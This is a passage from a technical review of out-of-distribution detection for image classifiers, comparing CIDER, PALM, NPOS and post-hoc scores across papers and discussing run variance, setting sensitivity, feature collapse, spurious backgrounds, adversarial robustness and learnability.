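Longer training alone probably doesn't explain most of CIDER's lead. CSI and SSD+ also trained for 500 epochs, but their average FPR95 was 67.5% and 67.2%, only about 3 points better than the energy score on the 200-epoch classifier.

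More training could even make an ordinary classifier worse at detection. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) examined models from torchvision, a widely used software library. The later versions classify familiar images more accurately but are significantly worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. They attribute the decline to the newer training recipes, based on how the recipes affect the largest logits of familiar and unfamiliar images. A cross-entropy network trained on CIDER's schedule might therefore have a higher or lower FPR95 than the published baseline.

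Weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small, further complicates PALM's comparison with CIDER. PALM uses 10⁻⁶, a hundred times smaller than the 10⁻⁴ in the CIDER paper. Lu and colleagues give the batch size and learning rate for their rerun of CIDER but not its weight decay. If the two networks used different values, part of PALM's lead could come from that difference.

### The same method in different papers

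A method's reported FPR95 can change by several points from one paper to the next, even with the same familiar data and type of network. These are average figures for CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34:

| Method | Ming and colleagues | Tao and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 70.7% | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| VOS | not reported | 68.2% | 64.2% |
| NPOS | not reported | 40.8% | 32.0% |
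| CIDER | 46.9% | not reported | 40.9% |

The 7-point difference for energy is more than half the size of CIDER's gain over SupCon. Tao and colleagues trained their baseline for half as many epochs, and its accuracy was 73.1% instead of 74.6%. NPOS leads energy by 30 to 46 points, depending on which papers the two numbers come from.

Part of the difference for NPOS may come from the use of different scores. Tao and colleagues use the softmax over prototype similarities, while Lu and colleagues list their NPOS result among those that use the KNN score.

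The most striking conflict is on Places365, where energy has an FPR95 of 81.4% in the CIDER paper and 44.2% in the NPOS paper. The NPOS paper probably has its Places365 and LSUN labels swapped. It reports 81.9% for energy on LSUN, so swapping the two columns would bring its Places365 result within half a point of the CIDER paper's. Its softmax result would also move close to the CIDER paper's. As printed, the table shows energy beating NPOS on Places365 by 36 points. Swapping the columns doesn't change the averages, so the 7-point disagreement between them remains.

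Lu and colleagues appear to have made a copying error in their CIFAR-10 results for ViM, which combines energy and feature distance. On four of the five unfamiliar sets, their ViM figures are identical to the ones Tao and colleagues print for ODIN. Their average FPR95 for ViM is 37.0%, compared with 28.4% in the NPOS paper. PALM's 15.0% is better than either, but the higher figure makes its lead over ViM look almost 9 points larger.

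CIDER's results differ even more on individual sets than on average. Between the original paper and the rerun by Lu and colleagues, its FPR95 fell from 71.7% to 46.0% on iSUN and from 23.1% to 12.6% on SVHN, but rose from 16.2% to 30.2% on LSUN. Its average improved in the rerun even though it did worse on LSUN, the set that contributed most to its original gain. Zou and colleagues, who developed DHE, later obtained an average of 48.9% for CIDER, 8 points worse than in the rerun.

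### Variation between training runs

Retraining the same network with different random starting values also changes the result. Over three runs on CIFAR-100, CIDER's average FPR95 was 46.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Ming and colleagues don't report repeated runs for SupCon. If SupCon's results vary about as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so the 13-point gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

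Chance matters much more for smaller gains and single test sets. On iSUN, CIDER averaged 62.2% with a standard deviation of 8.5 points, so its 3-point lead over KNN+ in the main comparison is weak evidence of the size of the true difference. On CIFAR-10, CIDER averaged 12.6% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and KNN+ had 13.7% in its single reported run, a difference that could easily be noise.

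The headline results also differ in how typical they are of repeated runs:

| Method and familiar data | Headline FPR95 | Average of repeated runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER, CIFAR-100 | 46.9% | 46.5% (3 runs) | 2.0 |
| PALM, CIFAR-100 | 28.0% | 31.3% (3 runs) | 3.9 |
| NPOS, ImageNet-100 | 5.8% | 7.4% (5 runs) | 0.8 |
| VOS, ImageNet-100 | 19.2% | 18.3% (5 runs) | 1.1 |

CIDER's headline result is slightly worse than its average, while the headline results for PALM and NPOS are better than their averages. The baseline for NPOS is VOS, whose headline result is worse than its average. Using averages for both methods reduces NPOS's lead over VOS from 13.4 points to 10.8.

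PALM outperforms CIDER in all three comparisons, but the size of its lead depends on which results are compared. The lead is 18.9 points between their headline results, 15.1 between their averages over repeated runs, and 9.5 between PALM's average and the better CIDER result from the rerun.

### Sensitivity to settings

PALM and NPOS both lose much of their advantage when certain settings change. The table compares the chosen values of these settings with neighbouring values, for PALM on CIFAR-100 and for NPOS with CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet-100.

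| Setting | FPR95 at the chosen value | FPR95 at neighbouring values |
|---|---|---|
| PALM: temperature | 28.0% at 0.1 | 49.7% at 0.05, 52.9% at 0.2 |
| NPOS: candidates per boundary sample | 5.8% at 1,000 | 10.8% at 800, 8.7% at 1,200 |
| NPOS: temperature | 5.8% at 8 | 6.3% at 7, 10.0% at 9 |
| NPOS: stored embeddings per class | 5.8% at 1,500 | 7.2% at 1,000, 6.8% at 2,000 |
| NPOS: epoch at which the outlier loss starts | 5.8% at 10 | 5.8% at 5, 16.2% at 15 |

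PALM's temperature matters more than the choice between PALM and CIDER. PALM uses a temperature of 0.1, and at either neighbouring value it does worse than CIDER with its published settings. At 0.3, PALM's FPR95 is 76.8%, which is worse than the energy score on an ordinary classifier. Since CIDER also uses 0.1, that value is a reasonable starting point for a developer, but it may not suit new data.

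With 600 candidates instead of 1,000, NPOS's FPR95 is 13 points higher, at 19.3%, which is about the same as VOS. It is hard to see why the difference is so large. NPOS keeps the candidate farthest from the familiar embeddings, and in 512 dimensions the farthest of 1,000 random points should be only about half a percent farther out than the farthest of 600. Training may therefore be more erratic than the standard deviation of 0.8 points suggests.

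Tao and colleagues describe NPOS as insensitive to the number of boundary samples, but FPR95 ranged from 6.1% with 300 samples to 10.6% with 100. That 4.5-point difference is about half of NPOS's 9.3-point lead over VOS+ in the main results.

### Whether the test sets influenced the settings

Ming and colleagues used test results to choose at least one of CIDER's settings. The prototype update factor α defaults to 0.95, but for CIFAR-100 they use 0.5, which gave the best average over the five unfamiliar test sets, the headline 46.9%. They say other values remain competitive. Most of CIDER's settings did not come from the test sets. Ming and colleagues took the learning rate, temperature and batch size from SSD+, and set the weight between the two losses so that both would start at similar values.

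Neither Lu and colleagues nor Tao and colleagues describe a separate set of unfamiliar images for choosing settings. Both groups compare settings on the same test sets they use for their main results, though this doesn't prove that they picked whichever value scored best. Lu and colleagues, for example, kept PALM's contrastive loss at a weight of 1 even though 0.5 gave a slightly lower FPR95. For NPOS, however, every chosen value in the table above has the lowest FPR95 of those tested.

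Choosing a setting by its test result makes a method look better even if the setting has no real effect. Suppose four values of a setting are equally good, each gets one training run, and results vary as much as PALM's do. The best of the four would have an FPR95 about 4 points below their true average by luck alone. PALM's headline FPR95 is a similar 3.3 points below its three-run average.

The separate validation images in OpenOOD v1.5 only partly solve this problem. For training methods, Zhang and colleagues use the original developers' settings where possible, so values that suited the old test sets can carry over into the benchmark.

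### Whether better classifiers explain the gain

A method might detect unfamiliar images better simply because it produces a better classifier. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) found that, across many network designs, accuracy on the known classes correlates strongly with the ability to recognise unknown ones. This was not obvious, since a stronger classifier might fit its features too closely to the known classes.

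The experiments with NPOS show both the tendency and its limits. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned three CLIP image encoders on ImageNet-100, once with cross-entropy and a softmax score and once with NPOS:

| Image encoder | Softmax: accuracy | Softmax: FPR95 | NPOS: accuracy | NPOS: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | 92.3% | 59.0% | 92.3% | 7.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.6% | 41.9% | 94.8% | 5.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 96.4% | 32.0% | 96.3% | 4.7% |

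Accuracy can't explain the advantage of NPOS over softmax in this experiment. The two methods have almost the same accuracy on each encoder, but their FPR95 differs by 27 to 51 points. NPOS on the least accurate encoder also detects unfamiliar inputs better than softmax on the most accurate one. Within each method, though, the more accurate encoder always detects them better. A better post-hoc score would close much of the gap between NPOS and softmax.

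Accuracy can't plausibly explain CIDER's 13-point advantage over SupCon in FPR95 on CIFAR-100 either, since their accuracies are 75.4% and 75.1%. Cross-entropy combined with SimCLR is less accurate than ordinary cross-entropy (73.5% compared with 74.6%), yet its FPR95 is 11 points better than energy's. Softmax and energy scores come from the same classifier, so their accuracy is identical, but their FPR95 differs by about 12 points.

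The torchvision models studied by Xiong and colleagues had higher accuracy but worse detection. The more accurate vision transformers in the OpenOOD tests had no clear advantage in detection either, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because most post-hoc scores suit ResNets better. Accuracy seems to predict detection reasonably well when the training method and the score stay the same, but poorly when either changes.

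### Independent comparisons

The OpenOOD results allow another test of CIDER's training with the type of score held fixed, because they include the KNN score on an ordinary classifier. CIDER also scores images by their distance to stored training embeddings. The table shows how much AUROC changes from ordinary training with KNN to CIDER:

| Familiar data | Change on near-OOD | Change on far-OOD |
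|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.1 | +1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | −7.1 | −1.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| ImageNet-1K | −2.1 | +2.0 |

CIDER is worse in five of the eight comparisons, and its largest gain is 2 points. Ming and colleagues report a 13-point gain, but their test was different. OpenOOD uses AUROC, on which CIDER's original gain over SupCon was only 1.5 points. It also leaves out LSUN and iSUN, and uses a smaller network for CIFAR-100. It doesn't include a SupCon network, so CIDER could still be better than SupCon on these images while both are worse than cross-entropy.

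On larger photographs, CIDER's advantage over SupCon was also smaller in the second comparison than in the first. Ming and colleagues fine-tuned the last block of a ResNet-34 on ImageNet-100 for 10 epochs with each loss, and CIDER did better on every unfamiliar set. Lu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with a learning rate ten times smaller, and CIDER was clearly worse than SupCon on iNaturalist and barely better on average.

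Two comparisons from 2026 also suggest that the benefit depends on the setting. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* found no consistent gain in AUROC from a general-purpose prototype loss. In the HyperTF experiments on sensor recordings, most of the gain from a compactness loss like CIDER's disappeared with a better score.

PALM's result has held up better on its original test sets. Peng and colleagues reran it on CIFAR-100 and got an average FPR95 of 33.4%, which is still better than any published average for CIDER. The rerun doesn't show how much of PALM's gain comes from using several prototypes, because it repeats the whole method.

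### What the training costs

Lu and colleagues timed one epoch on CIFAR-100 with a single graphics card. Multiplying by the number of epochs gives the approximate cost of each training run:

| Training | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.3 | 200 | 41 minutes |
| SupCon | 19.2 | 500 | 2.7 hours |
| PALM | 19.9 | 500 | 2.8 hours |
| CIDER | 23.7 | 500 | 3.3 hours |

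Most of the extra training time comes from contrastive training and the longer schedule, not from the prototypes. PALM takes only 3% longer to train than SupCon, and CIDER takes 23% longer. Training the ordinary classifier for 500 epochs would take about 1.7 hours at the measured speed, so the missing comparison would have been quick to run on CIFAR-100.

Fine-tuning takes less time. On ImageNet-100, NPOS took 30.8 minutes and VOS took 30.0, so the way NPOS generates outliers adds almost no training time there.

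PALM's total training time is higher if a developer has to search for good settings. Changing its temperature means training the network again, so testing five values would take about 14 hours on CIFAR-100. Changing the settings of a post-hoc score requires no retraining.

Zhang and colleagues found that several detectors, including KNN and CIDER, could take orders of magnitude longer to score images than the simplest methods. KNN is slow on an ordinary classifier too, so for a developer who already uses it, switching to CIDER would mainly add training time.

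## Whether distance from known classes means unfamiliarity

Softmax scores flag an image when the classifier gives no known class a high probability, and energy scores flag it when the logits for all known classes are low. Distance scores flag an image whose features are far from those of the known classes. None of these conditions is the same as belonging to an unknown class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this mismatch causes errors that a better scoring formula can't remove, because training a network only to separate known classes doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

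### Uncertain familiar images and confident mistakes

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a dog beside a car. These images are familiar, but a classifier can reasonably divide its probability among the labels. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such photographs and tested whether output scores could separate them from the unfamiliar images in *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), a test set with hand-picked classes. The scores achieved an AUROC of only about 60%.

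The opposite error occurs with the striped patterns in Textures. ImageNet classifiers were as confident about these as about familiar photographs, so output scores did little better than guessing at detecting them. Across 14 models and three unfamiliar datasets, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

Wrong labels in the training data add to the problem. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that networks trained on such data make low-confidence mistakes on known classes, and that these mistakes score similarly to unfamiliar images. Training methods that tolerate wrong labels can reduce the number of mistakes without removing the overlap in scores.

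### Missing features and irrelevant ones

Li and colleagues identify two reasons why distance scores fail. The features may not capture the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images, or they may capture it among many directions that don't help tell the two apart.

To measure the first problem, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of familiar images and one unfamiliar set. The oracle still made errors on difficult sets, even though it had unfamiliar examples to train on that a real detector would not have. With the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 points below perfect.

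For the second problem, they restricted the Mahalanobis score to between 32 and 256 main directions of the combined familiar and unfamiliar features, choosing the number that worked best. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped a vision transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and plants, so a developer would need to know in advance which unfamiliar images to expect.

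Adding a "none of these" class doesn't solve this either. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines and keyboards. (The mouse in CIFAR-100 is the animal, but Li and colleagues measured similarity between class names, which may link it to the computer device.)

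### Replies to the argument

These experiments show that detectors make the errors Li and colleagues describe, but they don't show that every error is irreducible. Their oracle is linear, so its performance isn't an upper limit for all detectors. For example, a nonlinear method might find a cluster of foxes surrounded by dogs, which the oracle would miss.

The argument also applies less strongly to networks that learn more than class boundaries. SimCLR's loss, for instance, rewards features that vary within a class, which may help with new classes. SupCon and CIDER reward such features much less. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes usually helps, but they still found both kinds of error in the largest models they tested.

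Some apparent failures come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 32.6% on scanned documents, well below chance. The test treated memos as unfamiliar although the network had trained on them. Retraining the network without memos raised the AUROC to 91.1%.

The corrected tests still support part of the wrong-questions argument. In 19 settings without this fault, Balachandran switched off parts of the network and gave its responses to a linear classifier, along with labelled unfamiliar examples. The classifier could detect unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 87% to 100%. Detectors without those labels did worse because they couldn't identify which part of the information in the responses to use.

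Balachandran also checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Only one pair, with CIFAR-100 as familiar and CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar, combined a near-perfect result for the labelled classifier with an AUROC below 65% for every ordinary detector. CIDER also does badly on this pair.

### How a new animal can land on "cat"

The most serious case of missing features is feature collapse, in which a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that maps a two-dimensional input space onto a line, so that a point far from the training data maps to the same place as a known class.

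Suppose a network distinguishes cats, airplanes and trucks by fur, wings and wheels. A cat and a fox then both have the features (1, 0, 0), so the fox is at distance zero from the cat prototype. With cosine similarities as logits and a temperature of 0.1, the softmax gives the fox a 99.99% probability of being a cat, and its energy score is the same as a cat's. No score computed from these features can distinguish the fox from a cat.

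In a very similar experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it labelled 95% of test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' features, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

Stronger compactness could make such failures more likely. Suppose the network also represents muzzle length, with values from 0.1 to 0.3 for cats and 0.8 for the fox. The network doesn't need this feature to tell cats from vehicles, and variation in it moves cats away from their prototype, so a compactness loss favours weakening it. The table shows the angle to a cat prototype with a fur value of 1 and average muzzle length.

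| Muzzle length in the features | Cats | Fox |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength | Up to 5.6° | 27.3° |
| One-tenth strength | Up to 0.6° | 3.4° |
| Absent | 0° | 0° |

At one-tenth strength, the fox's muzzle length still stands out from the variation among cats, so the Mahalanobis score could detect the fox. A KNN score would probably miss it if cats differed by much larger angles in other ways. Neither score can use muzzle length to detect the fox if that feature is gone.

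*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves a related result for training data from a single domain, such as one kind of medical scan. Every training image comes from the same domain, so features that identify it don't help to predict the class. A representation that keeps all the information about the class and as little else as possible therefore contains no information about the domain. The proof assumes that domain and class features are independent, and that training finds this ideal representation. Real networks often retain some domain information, as CIDER's success on house numbers suggests.

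### Whether tighter classes make detection worse

The evidence on compactness is mixed. In the center-loss experiment in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, detection fell slightly while classification accuracy rose. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes detectors' failure to detect simple geometric structures to neural collapse, the extreme tightening of classes late in training.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) found the opposite in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. They trained networks on ImageNet-100 with a projector after the encoder. The projector's fixed weights were designed to produce compact, evenly spaced classes, while an added loss kept the encoder's features more varied. The table compares the two layers. Lower variation means tighter classes, and the last column shows how often a small classifier trained on the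 features mislabelled images from new datasets.

| Network and layer | Variation within classes | FPR95 with energy | Error on new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-18, encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-18, projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny, encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

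The projector makes it harder to tell new classes from one another but easier to tell them from known classes. So even if it discards detail about foxes, a detector can still recognize them as unfamiliar, as long as what remains doesn't match a known class.

Other results in the same paper show that tightness alone doesn't determine how well a model detects unfamiliar inputs. A one-layer projector gave slightly tighter classes than a two-layer one (0.375 against 0.393) but a much worse FPR95 (87.4% against 65.1%). For ViT-Tiny, the full method gave looser classes than ordinary training but better detection. The baselines were also weak. The ordinary ResNet-18 had an FPR95 of 97.4%, which is worse than random guessing.

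Researchers disagree about what earlier work on feature normalisation shows. Harun and colleagues cite a study by Haas and colleagues as evidence that normalising features induces neural collapse and so improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites what appears to be the same line of work as evidence that features close to collapse harm detection, and that normalisation partly repairs the damage.

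For prototype-trained networks, the evidence is indirect. CIDER's near-OOD results on CIFAR-100 are consistent with feature collapse, but its results on CIFAR-10 are good even though it uses the same compactness loss. A more direct test would be to train the oracle of Li and colleagues on features from CIDER and from a cross-entropy network with the same training schedule. If the oracle did worse on CIDER's features, the prototype loss would have discarded useful information. If it did equally well on both, the problem would be how the distance score uses the features.

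*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) offers a simpler check for collapse: comparing the estimated densities of familiar and unfamiliar features. There is no collapse if the density ranges don't overlap, but overlap doesn't prove collapse, because a fox and an unusual cat can lie equally far from the cat prototype in different directions.

### Keeping or recovering the missing information

van Amersfoort and colleagues try to prevent collapse by limiting how much the network can shrink or stretch distances between inputs. In their approach, the features φ should approximately satisfy

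L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents different inputs from getting the same features, and the upper bound prevents a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features. They enforce these limits with connections that carry each layer's input forward and with a cap on how much each layer can amplify its input.

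With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, two methods had AUROCs of 49.8% and 87.6% without the constraint, and both reached about 96% with it. The constrained versions also used a different network design, so the constraint may not explain the whole gain. A strict lower bound would conflict with prototype training, which trains the network to give very different photographs of dogs nearly the same embedding.

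A second approach looks for evidence of something new as well as the absence of something known. According to the familiarity hypothesis, which Dietterich and Guyer proposed in 2022, detectors mostly respond to the absence of familiar features, so a detector trained on cats would miss a fox that had all the features of a cat. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports results consistent with this hypothesis. Handwritten characters from other alphabets were harder to distinguish from digits than noise was, probably because they share more strokes with digits.

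*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) therefore treats the part of an image that known features can't explain as possible evidence of novelty, and finds that this reduces missed anomalies. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) examines the classifier's last layer, where small weights suppress features that don't help identify a class. Its score uses the features both before and after this weighting, and removing either part worsened recognition of unknown classes. Neither approach can recover information that the encoder has discarded.

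### Familiar objects that look different

Blurry photographs, drawings of dogs, and pictures from a new camera can show a known class but have features far from those of the training photographs.

OpenOOD's full-spectrum tests measure this by adding three more sets of images of known classes to the familiar test set. ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs, and Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 of them across 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. ImageNet-R shows known objects in other styles, and ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs. The unfamiliar images stay the same, so any drop in AUROC comes from the detector ranking the added images as less familiar than the original ones. Softmax's near-OOD AUROC drops by 15 points, so the problem isn't limited to distance scores. Training on varied copies of each image also helped here.

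Whether a detector should accept a changed image depends on whether the classifier still labels it correctly. If the classifier mislabels a drawing of a dog as a cat, a warning is useful, but a full-spectrum score penalises it because the test counts the drawing as familiar.

*ImageNet-OOD* studies the same problem using new classes from ImageNet-21K. It removes visually ambiguous classes, which keeps incidental differences in appearance small. It found that many modern detectors respond more to changes in appearance than to new classes, and many of their improvements over older methods disappeared. PALM and CIDER similarly lost much of their advantage when researchers removed resizing artefacts from the small-image tests.

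Training on outliers can make a network worse at classifying familiar objects whose appearance has changed. Li and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally and one also trained to give uncertain predictions on outlier photographs. The second was better at detecting most new classes, but its classification accuracy on the changed images was more than 10% lower. It was also no better at detecting MNIST's handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outlier photographs.

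### When the background predicts the class

A prototype can represent a background as well as an object. Suppose 95% of the waterbirds in a training set appear over water and 5% over land. With one feature for the bird and another for water, most images are at (1, 1) and the rest at (1, 0), so the prototype, which is their average, is (1, 0.95). A waterbird on land is 0.95 from this prototype, and a boat on water, at (0, 1), is 1.00 away. A threshold that accepts the bird and rejects the boat would have to fall between these two close values.

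Separate prototypes for birds over water and birds over land would solve this example. The bird on land would then be at distance 0, and the boat would still be at distance 1. PALM might not find those groups, because it requires all the prototypes of a class to receive equal weight, and the land group is much smaller.

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adjusts class prototypes to reduce the influence of misleading features. On five datasets built to test the problem, its default version, using a pretrained ResNet-50, had an average AUROC of 85.0% and an average FPR95 of 49.1%. Results varied greatly between datasets. AUROC was 98.8% on WB, presumably Waterbirds, which shows birds against land and water backgrounds. On CA, presumably the CelebA collection of celebrity faces, AUROC was 61.6% and FPR95 was 93.7%. Two other ways of forming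 the prototypes gave average AUROCs within a point of the default, so the exact grouping procedure seems to matter little. Adjusting the prototypes can't remove a background cue if the features don't represent the object separately from its background.

### Inputs altered to evade detection

An adversary can slightly change an image's pixels so that the detector scores an unfamiliar image as familiar, or a familiar one as unfamiliar. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) separates these attacks from the better-known kind that makes the classifier choose the wrong known class. The two kinds need separate tests because a correct label doesn't guarantee a reliable warning score.

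Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, found that small, targeted changes to an input could easily reverse the decisions of strong detectors, whether they used softmax scores or Mahalanobis distances. This happened with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and either CIFAR-10 or SVHN as the unfamiliar data, so even the large visible difference between CIFAR-100 and SVHN gave little protection. Detection with CLIP was also severely vulnerable, despite CLIP's much larger training set.

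Combining several detectors reduced the damage but did not make them secure. The same was true of using relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts an image's distance to the training data as a whole from its distance to the nearest class.

The main defence is adversarial training, which includes altered images in the training data. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) reports that ODIN, Mahalanobis and ordinary training on outliers failed drastically even when images were changed very slightly. ALOE, the paper's own method, trains on altered versions of both familiar images and outliers. This considerably improved detection under attack and barely changed accuracy on unaltered images.

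*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) tested existing defences with larger input changes than earlier attacks had used, aimed at the whole system, and almost all the defences did worse than random guessing. Its own defence trains a separate network to distinguish familiar inputs from outliers, using altered examples of both. This defence did much better than earlier ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but, like ALOE, it needs real outliers for training.

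None of these results directly measures how well CIDER, PALM or NPOS withstands deliberate changes to an input. The methods' losses control where embeddings lie, but they don't limit how far an embedding can move when the pixels change slightly. Wider gaps between prototypes therefore don't by themselves protect against deliberate changes.

### When detection can be learned at all

A detector that trains only on familiar data can't know where unfamiliar data will appear. Li and colleagues give an example with a single number in place of an image. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar one is

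p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar) = exp(2x − 2)

This ratio rises with x, so the best rule is to flag high values, which gives an AUROC of 92.1%. Flagging values by their distance from 0, in either direction, gives 85.5%. If the unfamiliar values were instead centred on −2, the distance rule would still give 85.5%, but flagging high values would give only 7.9%. Distance from the familiar data is therefore a reasonable choice when nothing is known about the unfamiliar data, even though it isn't the best rule in either case.

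In learning theory, the general question is whether one training procedure, given enough familiar data, can come close to the best possible detector for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in some range. In the example above, the familiar data are the same in both cases but the best detectors differ, so no procedure that uses only familiar data can find both.

Fang and colleagues raised this question in 2022, and Fang, Li and Liu develop the answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They identify a necessary condition for detection to be learnable and use it to prove that learning is impossible in several settings, but note that some assumptions behind these results may not hold in practice. For instance, if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, a detector that accepts exactly the familiar region is correct wherever the unfamiliar inputs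 lie, though it still has to be able to learn that region.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several cases that are unlearnable under a strict definition become learnable under a weaker one, and they provide algorithms for the learnable cases. The strict definition requires one amount of training data to be enough for every problem in the range, while the weaker one lets the necessary amount depend on the problem.

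Photographs of foxes and cats rarely overlap as images, so these theorems don't rule out a detector that tells them apart. But if the encoder gives both animals the same features, a detector that uses only those features can't separate them, no matter how much familiar data it has.
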